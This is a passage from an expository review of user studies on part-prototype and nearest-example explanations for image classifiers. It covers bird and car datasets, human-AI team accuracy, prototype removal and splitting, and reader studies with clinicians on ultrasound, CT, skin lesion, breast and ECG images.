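In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) compared PIP-Net with their own method, DisParQ, and with CFM in a study of 120 participants recruited through Clickworker. DisParQ divides an image into regions and assigns each location to exactly one part concept, which it learns without class labels. CFM finds visual concepts and names them with words. Each participant answered 42 questions about images of birds, cars and the varied objects in PartImageNet, a dataset with labeled parts.

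Half of the questions were about consistency. Participants saw several image patches for one prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the patches all showed the same feature. Overall, they rated DisParQ significantly higher than both other methods, with the largest advantage on birds. On PartImageNet, all three methods received similarly low ratings.

The other questions tested matching directly. Participants saw a prototype's patches alongside a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region that the model had matched to the prototype. They could also answer "none of the above", so guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time.

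| Method | Birds (CUB) | Cars | PartImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| PIP-Net | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 60.1% |
| CFM | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |

People found the matched region far more often than they would have by guessing, but they still missed it about three times in ten with the best method. On birds, DisParQ did not significantly outperform PIP-Net.

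On PartImageNet, DisParQ led PIP-Net by 16 points in matching, although people found its prototypes no more consistent. One possible reason is that the four regions people chose from came from the method under test. DisParQ's regions never overlap, so its wrong options may have been easier to rule out. A fairer comparison would offer the same four regions for every method.

The number of prototypes is also small. Three groups of 40 people saw different sets, each with seven prototypes per method for each kind of question, so the consistency ratings for birds come from only seven prototypes per method. With 120 participants, the study measures opinions of those prototypes quite precisely, but another seven could give a different result.

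The matching task is also easier than judging a bird explanation. A participant who sees a prototype of heads can pick the head in the new image without knowing whether that head resembles the prototype closely enough to suggest the same species. The study did not include ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so the 65% cannot be compared with the 40% of ProtoPNet matches that people found similar in Davoodi and colleagues' experiment.

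Replacing the distance in ProtoPNet with cosine similarity, a smaller change, may also help. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* reports a user study in which people perceived the resulting prototypes as more similar by a ratio of 3 to 2. The results of Davoodi and colleagues only partly support this. TesNet uses cosine similarity and had the best matches, but Deformable ProtoPNet also uses it and did worse than the original ProtoPNet.

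### Whole images that look too similar

In nearest-example explanations on the CUB bird dataset, the neighbors usually look like the photograph being classified even when the predicted species is wrong, so people accept many wrong labels. The images are not marked to show whether the plumage, the pose or the background determined the vote.

The evidence on whole images is less direct. HIVE, Davoodi and colleagues, and Pardyl and colleagues all asked people about the similarity of image parts, whereas the studies of nearest examples recorded only whether people accepted the label. It is not yet known whether people would rank whole neighboring images in the same order as the network does.

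Part-prototypes give people specific matches to check, and someone who sees skis matched to a wheel can reject that match without any expertise. But a poor match doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong. TesNet, with one prototype per class, classified about 88% of images correctly despite its poor matches, so a person who rejected every prediction with an odd match would have rejected many correct ones. If a nearest-example explanation showed five similar gulls, the same person would find nothing to reject, even if the label were wrong.

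## Experiments in which people correct the classifier

Rejecting a wrong label is useful only if someone then acts on the rejection. In studies of nearest examples, people classify the images the classifier is unsure about, and in studies of part-prototypes, they edit the model by removing or splitting its prototypes.

### Dividing the work by confidence

In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how accurate a team would be if people judged only the labels with confidence below a threshold. They tuned the threshold on 2,000 images for ImageNet and 1,000 for CUB. They took people's accuracy from the accept-or-reject trials in which confidence fell below the threshold, rather than running a separate experiment with teams.

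For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the threshold was 0.45. The classifier was more confident than that on 88.50% of the images, and 89.15% of those labels were correct. On the other 11.50%, people judged the label correctly 84.62% of the time. Team accuracy is the weighted average:

$$0.8850 \times 89.15\% + 0.1150 \times 84.62\% = 88.63\%$$

The classifier's own score comes from a fixed rule that accepts every label above the threshold and rejects every label below it. This rule is right on 86.11% of the images. Labels above the threshold contribute 78.90 points, as they do for the team, so the other 7.21 points come from wrong labels that the rule rejects. About 63% of the labels below the threshold are therefore wrong (7.21 out of 11.50). People were right about 84.62% of these labels, compared with 63% for the rule, but the labels cover only 11.5% of the images, so the overall gain is 2.52 points.

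Both scores include credit for rejecting wrong labels. The same figures imply that ResNet-50's label was right on about 83.2% of all images. The team cannot correctly label more images than that, because people can only accept or reject the label. At least 5.4 of the team's 88.63 points therefore come from images that end up without a label. Rejecting wrong labels is still useful if a specialist can look at the rejected images.

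### Gains with and without explanations

| Display | ImageNet: classifier alone | ImageNet: team | ImageNet: gain | CUB: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 86.11% | 88.63% | +2.52 | +0.07 |
| kNN | 85.95% | 87.24% | +1.29 | −0.74 |
| CHM-Corr | 85.36% | 87.89% | +2.53 | +0.77 |

On ImageNet, the human-AI team gained as much accuracy without an explanation as with CHM-Corr, which marks matching patches in the input and the training images. The whole gain may therefore come from sending people the images the classifier is uncertain about. The gain was smaller with the kNN classifier, which could be due to the examples it shows or the particular mistakes it makes.

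On CUB, where people depend more on the explanation, the gains are close to zero. CHM-Corr has the largest gain, but it starts from a less accurate classifier. On both datasets, the most accurate team is the one that uses the ordinary ResNet-50 and sees no explanation.

Differences of this size are also hard to distinguish from chance. The 84.62% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is based on 455 answers, which gives a margin of about ±3.3 points. Because people decide only 11.5% of the images, this becomes about ±0.4 points of team accuracy, before accounting for each person giving several answers. The 0.7-point difference between CHM-Corr's gain on CUB and the gain without an explanation may not be reliable.

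### The claim of complementary performance

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a team of people and a classifier can be more accurate than either alone on both datasets. Their calculation supports this for some of the classifiers, but it combines accuracies measured on two different mixtures of images.

The classifier's accuracy comes from the ordinary test images, where about 63% of ResNet-50's low-confidence labels on ImageNet are wrong. People's accuracy comes from an experiment in which half of all predictions were wrong, making wrong labels about three times as common as in the test set. As a result, 408 of the 455 low-confidence labels that people judged were wrong. Rejecting all of them without looking would have scored 89.67%, five percentage points more than the participants achieved.

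How much this matters depends on how people treated the 47 correct labels among the 455. The table below shows possible combinations of rates that fit the 385 right answers people gave. The last two columns apply these rates to the test set's mix of correct and incorrect labels.

| Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy on low-confidence test images | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|
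| 100% | 82.8% | 89.2% | +3.1 |
| 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% | +2.5 |
| 50% | 88.6% | 74.2% | +1.3 |
| 0% | 94.4% | 59.2% | −0.4 |

The published gain of 2.52 points is right if people were equally good at accepting correct labels and rejecting wrong ones. If the low confidence on the screen made them inclined to reject, the real gain is smaller. For the gain to disappear, people would have had to accept fewer than about one in eight of the correct labels, which is unlikely. On CUB, participants accepted many wrong labels, so a sample with too many wrong labels could instead make them look less accurate than they would be in ordinary use.

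The comparison with people alone has a similar problem, because their scores, such as 65.50% on CUB without an explanation, also come from trials in which half the predictions were wrong. If people accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones at the same rates on ordinary CUB images, their accuracy would be about 83% without an explanation, 87% with kNN and 81% with CHM-Corr. The kNN group would then score highest, as the nearest-example group did in the 2021 estimate for dogs in their natural proportions. Its overtrust may still be dangerous if the errors are serious.

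Even the "people alone" saw the classifier's label and confidence on every trial. They differed from the team only in judging all the images instead of just the uncertain ones. Lay people identifying the CUB birds without a classifier would have done far worse. The comparison therefore shows what a confidence threshold adds for people who already have the classifier's help.

### Letting people choose the patches

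In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues tested CHM-Corr++, an interactive display that lets people change the classifier's answer by choosing which patches it compares. In one case, CHM-Corr had labeled a Cardinal as a Summer Tanager using only patches from the bird's body. When the user also selected the beak, the label changed to Cardinal.

Participants, however, had to accept or reject the classifier's first label. Someone who had found the right answer by correcting the classifier received the same credit for rejecting "Summer Tanager" as someone who rejected it on a hunch. The experiment therefore measured whether correcting the classifier helps people verify its labels, not whether people and the classifier together name more birds correctly.

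The 18 participants made 1,400 decisions in sets of 20. They completed 28 sets with the ordinary display and 42 with the interactive one, and about half the labels were wrong in each.

| Display | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.21% | 60.13% | 72.68% |
| Interactive | 86.79% | 59.39% | 73.57% |

The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the interactive display. The 95% range for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about −5 to +6.5 points. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats the sets as independent even though most people contributed several.

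When the first label was correct, participants also trusted it more if it stayed the same. They accepted it 90.80% of the time when their selections left it unchanged and 75.21% of the time when it changed to a wrong label. They rejected a wrong first label 62.11% of the time when it changed to another wrong label, between the rates for wrong labels that stayed the same and those that changed to the correct species.

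The participants' strategy of judging a label by whether it changed had some merit. The averages imply that roughly a quarter of the correct labels changed after people selected patches, compared with somewhere between half and three-quarters of the wrong ones. But a person who accepted every unchanged label and rejected every changed one would have been right only about 64% to 73% of the time. The participants were already about that accurate, so relying on the changes could not have made them much more accurate.

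Users cannot get the right label by selecting patches if none of the 50 training images from CHM-Corr's initial kNN search shows the right species. For a Chipping Sparrow that CHM-Corr first labeled a Baird's Sparrow, one user's selections led to three other incorrect sparrow labels.

### Removing prototypes

A part-prototype model allows a more lasting correction. If a prototype shows a branch instead of a bird, removing it affects the classification of every later photograph that the model would have compared with that branch. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, in which a person marks prototypes to forget or keep. The method then trains ProtoPNet further, penalizing prototypes that respond to the patches marked "forget" or stop responding to those marked "keep".

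A single round of feedback is often not enough. On five bird species whose photographs have backgrounds that hint at the species, the model learned branches and sky as prototypes. After the first correction, it replaced the branches in one class with a chain, which then had to be forbidden too. After two rounds, all the prototypes were acceptable. The model's F1 score, which combines how many members of a class it finds with how often its labels are right, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays for COVID-19, where the training images contained annotations and other misleading clues, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

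These scores describe the corrected model, not the people who use it. The later version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* adds an online experiment in which lay people supplied the feedback, and reports that the feedback was simple to give and effective at removing misleading prototypes. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) instead collects ratings of prototype quality and trains a second model to imitate them. It also measures the quality of the corrected model, and on CUB, ProtoPNet began to improve once there were 300 ratings.

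In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) wanted people to see the effect of a correction within seconds. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the network and prototypes fixed and changes only the weights that turn similarity scores into class scores. Many different weightings fit the training data almost equally well. When a user removes a prototype, Proto-RSet looks for a weighting that gives it zero weight and keeps the training loss within a fixed limit. In the user study, the limit was 20% above the lowest loss. If no such weighting exists, the user gets a warning that removing the prototype would harm the model.

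Donnelly and colleagues deliberately introduced an obvious flaw by adding a colored square to every training photograph of the first 100 CUB species, with a different color for each species. They then trained a ProtoPNet on the resulting dataset. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed only a square. Participants recruited through Prolific had to find and remove such prototypes, which takes patience but no knowledge of birds.

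Fifty-one people completed the task. Twenty were rejected because they found at most two of the 27 clear cases or removed more than two prototypes from photographs without a square. The remaining 31 removed 80.8 prototypes on average, about three times the number of clear cases. Since the screening allowed each person at most two removals from photographs without a square, most of the extra ones must have come from photographs with a square, perhaps from patches that showed part of the square and part of the bird.

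The task took 33.6 minutes on average, including 2.1 minutes of computation. The model's accuracy on clean validation photographs fell by 0.5 points. Setting the weights of the same prototypes to zero would have lowered it by 6.4 points, so Proto-RSet prevented most of the loss. Nobody tested whether removing the squares from the explanations helped people judge the model's labels. The paper's conclusion that lay people can use the tool needs qualifying, because two in five of those who finished the task did not meet the paper's own standard.

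### Splitting mixed prototypes

Some prototypes show the bird but mix several of its parts. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a PIP-Net prototype whose patches include both heads and wings, so people cannot tell which part the model has found. Removing the prototype would discard useful evidence, so their method, YoursProtoP, splits it in two.

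The user sorts the patches into Concept A, Concept B or "something else". YoursProtoP copies the filter that detects the prototype, then trains the original to respond to one concept and the copy to the other. The rest of the network stays frozen during this step. Afterward, a short round of training adjusts the weights that connect the two new prototypes to the classes.

Michalski and colleagues recruited 54 people on Prolific, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Each person saw ten prototypes and decided whether each was inconsistent. When they judged a prototype inconsistent, they sorted its patches, and the website split it in two during the study. They then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

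| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between participants on the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

An algorithm chose the ten PIP-Net prototypes whose patches fell into the most dissimilar groups. Participants therefore saw the worst cases, and the high rates of inconsistency do not describe PIP-Net's prototypes in general. Participants' agreement on birds and cars suggests that the mixtures were easy to see. For pets, the authors think many prototypes contained more than two concepts, which would make a division into A and B arbitrary.

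The ratings after the split are weaker evidence. Participants had just called the prototype inconsistent and sorted the patches themselves when they rated whether the result was better, so some would probably have said yes to any change. The study had no control group that received a random split of the same patches, so it is unclear how much of the 88.3% came from this tendency.

Body-part labels on the CUB photographs allow a more objective measure called purity, which is the share of a prototype's patches that contain its most common part. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 after splitting, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The algorithm made these splits by itself, but participants' splits would probably give similar figures, because their sorting agreed with the algorithm's 92% of the time on birds. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number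 of splits grew.

Michalski and colleagues measured the consistency of the prototypes. Participants never judged whether a label was right or guessed which class the model had chosen, before or after the split. Clearer prototypes might help people guess the model's choice, since people predicted ProtoConcepts' choices better than ProtoPNet's when they saw several pictures per prototype. They would help less with verifying a label, which also requires knowing how the same part differs between species.

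## Reader studies with clinicians

Lay people who judge bird labels usually don't know how the species differ, which limits how much an explanation can help them. Clinicians have the relevant knowledge for medical images, and a wrong label can do far more harm in medicine. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a set of images with and without help, and researchers compare their answers with the known ones. Few groups have run reader studies of explanations that use part-prototypes or similar cases, and most of these studies had ten readers or fewer.

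### Gestational age from ultrasound images

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the United Kingdom to estimate gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has advanced, from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. The pregnancies ranged from 13 to 42 weeks. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. In the study they judged the age by eye, which they are not trained to do, so their errors are weak evidence of how accurate they are at work.

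The researchers adapted ProtoPNet, which compares regions of an image with learned parts of training images. Because ProtoPNet sorts images into classes, they divided the ages into 13 ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. They also let several age ranges share a prototype, assuming that the same feature can be useful at more than one age. The model had 65 prototypes, too many to show. After the researchers removed the small weights, four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

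The clinicians first estimated the ages alone. At least 24 hours later, they estimated them again with the model's age range on the screen. After another break of at least 24 hours, they also saw the matching prototypes and heatmaps. The instructions explained the "this looks like that" principle but not how to use it.

| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
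| Mean absolute error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate lowered the error significantly, but the further drop of 1.4 days with the prototypes was not significant (p = 0.6). That test treats the two stages as if different clinicians had taken part in each. The paper also lists each clinician's change, and a paired calculation from those figures gives a range for the average effect of the prototypes, from a 4.5-day improvement to a 1.7-day worsening. The study therefore found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

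Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to both improvements. If it did, the prototypes account for less than 1.4 days of the improvement. A second group that repeated the task with only the estimate would have shown how much practice contributed.

The model's own mean error was 9.4 days. Even with both kinds of help, the clinicians' mean error was about five days higher, so the study found no complementary performance.

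### Weight of advice and appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. They measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by how far the clinicians moved toward the model. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is a clinician's estimate before seeing the model's, *p*<sub>2</sub> the estimate afterward and *m* the model's estimate, the weight of advice is

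$$\text{WoA} = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1 - m}$$

Suppose a clinician first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220, and the clinician then changes the answer to 213. The weight of advice is (200 − 213)/(200 − 220) = 0.65, which was also the average in the second stage. A clinician who ignores the model gets 0, and one who adopts its estimate gets 1. The calculation excludes images where the first estimate was within a week of the model's.

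A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is good. For their measure of appropriate reliance, the researchers therefore ask two yes-or-no questions about each image, where *y* is the true age:

$$R = 1 \text{ if } |p_2 - m| < |p_1 - m|, \qquad E = 1 \text{ if } |m - y| < |p_1 - y|$$

*R* is 1 if the clinician moved closer to the model's estimate and 0 otherwise. *E* is 1 if the model was more accurate than the clinician's first estimate and 0 otherwise. Reliance is appropriate when *R* and *E* are equal. Moving toward a less accurate model is over-reliance, and not moving toward a more accurate one is under-reliance.

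If the true age in the example is 215 days, the clinician was off by 15 days at first and the model by 5, so moving to 213 counts as appropriate. If the true age is 208 days, the clinician was off by 8 days and the model by 12, so the same move counts as over-reliance, although it reduces the clinician's error from 8 days to 5. The measure depends on whether the model was closer than the clinician's first estimate, not on whether the clinician's answer improved. It also treats a move of one day the same as a move of 20.

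The published ratios imply that in the third stage, clinicians under-relied on the model for roughly 20% of the images and over-relied on it for roughly 10%. People in the bird studies mostly erred by accepting wrong labels, but these clinicians more often failed to use the model's better estimate. One reason is that the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so they had fewer chances to over-rely on it.

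Both measures probably overstate the model's influence somewhat. Estimates by eye vary between attempts, so a clinician whose first guess was far off would tend to land closer to the model's estimate the second time, even without looking at it.

### Who gained from the prototypes

Individual results varied widely around the average. Between the second and third stages, six clinicians improved and four got worse. The changes in error ranged from a 7.1-day decrease, for two clinicians, to a 4.6-day increase.

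Some of these changes probably occurred because clinicians followed the model more or less often. One of the two who improved by 7.1 days wrote that the explanations showed which area the model was using and increased their trust. This clinician's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time in the second stage and 98% in the third. Another clinician lost interest in the algorithm because of the explanations and stopped revealing its predictions. That clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. Two others agreed with the model on every image in both stages, and their errors changed by only 1.1 and 0.4 days. However, the second clinician who improved by 7.1 days rarely agreed with the model in either stage (29% and 37%), so agreement does not explain all of the changes.

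If the prototypes mainly made some clinicians more likely to follow the model and others less likely, their value depended on the model being good. A more useful explanation would help clinicians judge when to follow the model. There is little sign that the prototypes did this, since appropriate reliance rose by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not significant.

Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that people knew when the explanations helped them. But the clinicians gave these ratings after the third stage, and nothing known beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, though with ten people only a very strong link would have shown up.

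The researchers had expected explanations to increase trust, which would then increase reliance and accuracy. Clinicians' average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 on a five-point scale, and their agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10. Neither change was significant. Their confidence in their own estimates rose significantly, but only by 0.06 points, and some may have become more confident because they were doing the task for the third time. Over the whole study, their comfort with using such algorithms in practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50.

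The clinicians' comments suggest why the prototypes did not convince them. One wrote that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Lay people had similar complaints about ProtoPNet's matches on photographs, but the clinicians were also used to working with measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none had used heatmaps before. Another clinician could not understand why some explanations came from completely different stages of pregnancy. The shared prototypes may explain this, because a match that the model counts toward several age ranges can look like a mistake to a clinician.

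### Lung nodules with Proto-Caps

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) compared the images on which the model was badly wrong with the rest, which the ultrasound study did not do. Six radiologists, four of whom had more than nine years of experience, rated how likely lung nodules on CT scans were to be malignant, from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant).

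Their model, Proto-Caps, first scores a nodule on attributes that radiologists use, such as how round it is and how sharp its margin is. For each attribute, it stores typical nodules from the training data, and it derives the malignancy rating from the closest one for each attribute. Unlike in ProtoPNet, the radiologist sees an example nodule for each attribute, without a box marking a matching region.

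The 36 test cases came in three versions, with 12 nodules in each. The first version showed radiologists only the model's malignancy rating, the second added attribute scores, and the third added prototypes as well. Half of the model's ratings in each version were wrong. The radiologists then gave their own rating, so this study measured decisions as well as opinions.

The radiologists were most accurate with scores and prototypes when the model was right, and least accurate with them when it was wrong. Scores alone made little difference when the model was wrong. The radiologists were fairly confident in the model's correct ratings in every version, but their confidence in its wrong ratings tended to grow as the explanation became longer.

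Nearest examples had a similar effect in the dog-breed experiments, where people accepted more correct labels and more wrong ones. Proto-Caps was 93% accurate in its original tests, so an explanation that makes radiologists follow it more often could raise their average accuracy in ordinary use. But the model's errors would be harder to catch, and catching them is the main reason for having a radiologist check the result in cancer diagnosis.

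The evidence is limited, however. Six radiologists judging six nodules give only 36 answers for each combination of version and correctness, so a rate of 70% could be off by about 15 points. Each version also used different nodules, and those in the third may have had more misleading errors. Gallée and colleagues add that the radiologists saw a single slice with fixed contrast and no patient history, whereas they normally scroll through the whole scan. Being less sure of their own judgment may have made them more willing to follow the model.

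Five of the six radiologists said that the attribute scores helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Some described the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of the criteria to check. Their answers did not reveal that the prototypes were associated with lower accuracy when the model was wrong.

### Similar cases for skin lesions

Doctors already compare patients with earlier cases, so showing them whole images of similar cases fits their habits. Computer scientists call this content-based image retrieval. It works like a nearest-neighbor classifier, except that the program returns the closest labeled images instead of using their labels to predict a class.

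In *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues tested retrieved images as one of several forms of AI support for diagnosing skin lesions. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) cites the study's conclusion that users tend to prefer other kinds of support in the long term, such as a probability for each diagnosis. Gassner and colleagues thought people might trust retrieval more if it were easier to interpret, so they built a version that uses saliency maps, a type of heatmap, to focus the search on the lesion.

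They then tested it at the University Hospital Zurich with eight residents and a dermatologist who had more than 25 years of experience. Each person diagnosed 100 randomly chosen close-up images of skin lesions, assigning each to one of seven categories. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, each rotated by 180 degrees and shown with the six most similar images and their correct diagnoses. The saliency maps were not shown.

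Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and all nine participants improved. The resident with the lowest score went from 38% to 79%, and the dermatologist went from 85% to 92%. The number of other lesions wrongly diagnosed as melanoma, the most dangerous category, fell from 171 to 81, and the number of missed melanomas fell from 21 to 14 out of 64.

This is a far larger improvement than any study of part-prototypes has found, but comparing pictures may explain little of it. Each of the six images was labeled with its diagnosis, and the most common diagnosis among the six was right 89.2% of the time. A participant who ignored the pictures and chose the most common label would have scored higher than the participants did on average. Only the dermatologist (92% against 89%) and the best resident (96% against 92%) did better than this method. Their results suggest that skilled readers can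 improve on the most common label, but each read only 100 images, so a lead of three or four points could be due to chance.

In this study, the retrieved images rarely misled participants. Across the 900 diagnoses, participants corrected 224 mistakes and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the new answer matched the most common label among the retrieved images. That label was wrong for about 97 images, and participants gave up a correct answer for it on roughly one in eight of them. This rate does not include wrong answers that the retrieved images confirmed.

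Two features of the study may have limited the harm. The six images were the closest matches regardless of diagnosis, so a participant could see, for example, four moles and two melanomas and notice that the case was uncertain. In the usual nearest-example display for birds, all the images come from the predicted species. The lesions were also a random sample, in which the algorithm was usually right, whereas half of the predictions in most of the bird experiments were wrong. When the algorithm is usually right, a participant who trusts it more will almost always score better.

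As in the ultrasound study, everyone worked first alone and then with help, and no control group diagnosed the images twice without help. Practice is unlikely to explain all of the 22.7-point gain, but it may have contributed. Gassner and colleagues also took the test images from the same collection as the retrieved ones, and a clinic with different cameras and patients might find fewer good matches. The study does not replicate the 2020 experiment because it had no group that saw probabilities. Such a group would have shown whether the images add anything beyond their labels.

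### Expert ratings of prototypes

Two other evaluations asked people with medical training for their opinion of prototypes but did not measure their decisions.

In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (2025), Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues used ProtoPNet to classify breast lesions as benign or cancerous. The images came from digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. Two radiologists rated the explanations on scales from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as acceptable.

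| What the radiologists rated | Radiologist 1: acceptable | Radiologist 2: acceptable | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.4 |
| Clinical relevance of malignant prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.9 |
| Similarity of matched regions | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.85 |
| Trust in the classification | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 2.55 |

The prototypes for cancer, where an explanation matters most, did worst. One radiologist said that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs radiologists learn to look for, and suggested that the computer might use a different range of grays. That interpretation is generous, because some of the prototypes may not have been signs of cancer. The model was trained on only 200 scans from 101 patients, and its balanced accuracy was only 70%.

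Low trust in such a model may be justified. Berti and colleagues do not split the trust scores by whether the classification was correct, so readers cannot tell from them whether the explanations helped the radiologists distinguish correct classifications from incorrect ones. Because there were only two raters and they differed on many items, the scores are best read as feedback for the developers.

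In *ProtoSSL* (2026), Song, Sethi and colleagues compare two ways of learning prototypes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Each prototype is a one-second stretch of a recording rather than a region of an image. The usual method learns prototypes from recordings labeled with diagnoses. ProtoSSL first looks for recurring patterns in a large collection of recordings without using labels, then assigns those patterns to diagnoses.

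Seven final-year medical students evaluated both models on 20 recordings covering four diagnoses, without knowing which model was which. They called 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the model trained with labels. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches convincing, compared with 67.9% of the other model's. The p-value for both differences was 0.0156, the lowest this test can produce with seven people, so every student must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. The students agreed only modestly about individual prototypes.

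The model with the less popular prototypes was slightly more accurate on this dataset. Song and colleagues suggest that training with labels favors patterns that separate the diagnoses, even if those patterns are not the clearest examples of each diagnosis. A student looking for the textbook form of a heart attack may therefore prefer the less accurate model's prototypes.

The researchers used only recordings that both models had classified correctly. This prevented wrong diagnoses from affecting the ratings of the explanations, but it also means the ratings do not show whether the students could have recognized a mistake.

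### Whether there is only one clinician reader study

Le and colleagues searched four databases for their survey and included 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging. Among the 26 core papers that use image parts or whole cases as explanations, they found two that tested the explanations with people. In one, the participants were a medical student and a non-expert. The other is the ultrasound study, which they describe as the only reader study with clinicians. It is also the only one to reach the last of the survey's five proposed levels of evaluation, which tests whether clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

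The claim holds for those 26 papers but not for the field. The Proto-Caps study, which appeared a year before the ultrasound study, also compared radiologists' decisions with and without prototypes. The survey's core includes the same group's earlier paper on a lung-nodule model, but the survey does not mention the later test with radiologists.

The survey's rules also exclude some relevant work. They leave out ordinary image retrieval, including studies like the one in Zurich. The survey's core set of classification papers omits those that apply an existing design, such as ProtoPNet, unchanged to a new organ or type of image, as the tomosynthesis study does. The survey also excludes signals such as ECGs. Including signals would add work by Barnett and colleagues, which Song and colleagues cite as an example of a study that measured whether prototype explanations improve clinicians' performance.

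## Interviews and ratings of what people prefer

Task scores show only whether an explanation helped with a task, so researchers have used interviews and surveys to study whether people would want the explanation and what they would use it for. In one interview study, unlike in the experiments above, the same people saw both nearest examples and part-prototypes, and most liked part-prototypes best. In a large survey that did not include part-prototypes, people strongly preferred training images to heatmaps.

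### Merlin users and four mock-up explanations

For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues, some of whom had worked on HIVE, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology with more than a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. All but one used the app at least once a week. The researchers chose them through a screening survey to get a mix of backgrounds, from beginners to ornithologists and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it.

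The interviews took place over Zoom in July and August 2022 and lasted about an hour. Participants saw three real identifications by Merlin. One was correct, one was a mistake that experienced birders might also make (a Marsh Wren labeled as a House Wren), and one was a mistake that no person would make. The interviewers then introduced four kinds of explanation in random order:

- a heatmap;
- the training photographs of the predicted species that looked most similar to the input;
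- a list of concepts such as "long beak", each with a number for how much it counted;
- boxes that matched parts of the bird to parts of training photographs.

All four explanations were mock-ups that Kim and colleagues designed themselves because they had no access to Merlin's classifier. They told participants this and asked them what they liked and disliked about each explanation and whether they wanted it in the app. They did not measure whether any of the explanations helped people judge an identification correctly.

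| Explanation | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Quick to take in; can show how a mistake arose | Too coarse (10 people); does not show why a region mattered |
| Nearest examples | Easy to understand; help with deciding when to trust the app (4) | Uninformative (8); add little to the photographs already in the app (4) |
| Concepts | Break the bird into parts, as birders do | Concepts too general (4); numbers off-putting (4) |
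| Part-prototypes | Favorite of 14 people; visual, and close to how birders compare birds | Cluttered (5); some parts ambiguous (3) or uninteresting, such as feet (3) |

The numbers count people who raised a point in conversation, so more might have agreed if the interviewers had asked them directly.

One participant liked being able to compare the nearest examples independently, but found the display too vague because it did not show which features the classifier had used. Another worried that the examples would mislead non-experts when species differ only slightly, as happened in the experiments with dog breeds and gulls. A third called the examples "cheating interpretability" unless the classifier actually identifies birds by grouping similar photographs.

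Merlin already shows photographs of each species it suggests, and two participants preferred these to the nearest examples because the pictures are better. The complaint that nearest examples add little may therefore not apply to a classifier that gives only a label.

The mock-ups may also have made part-prototypes look better than they would in practice, because no trained model had produced the matches. In Davoodi and colleagues' experiment, people did not find most of ProtoPNet's real matches similar. One Merlin user said that the app's answer would be less believable if it matched parts that did not look alike. The 14 votes therefore show that people like the idea of comparing parts, but they might like an actual ProtoPNet's output less.

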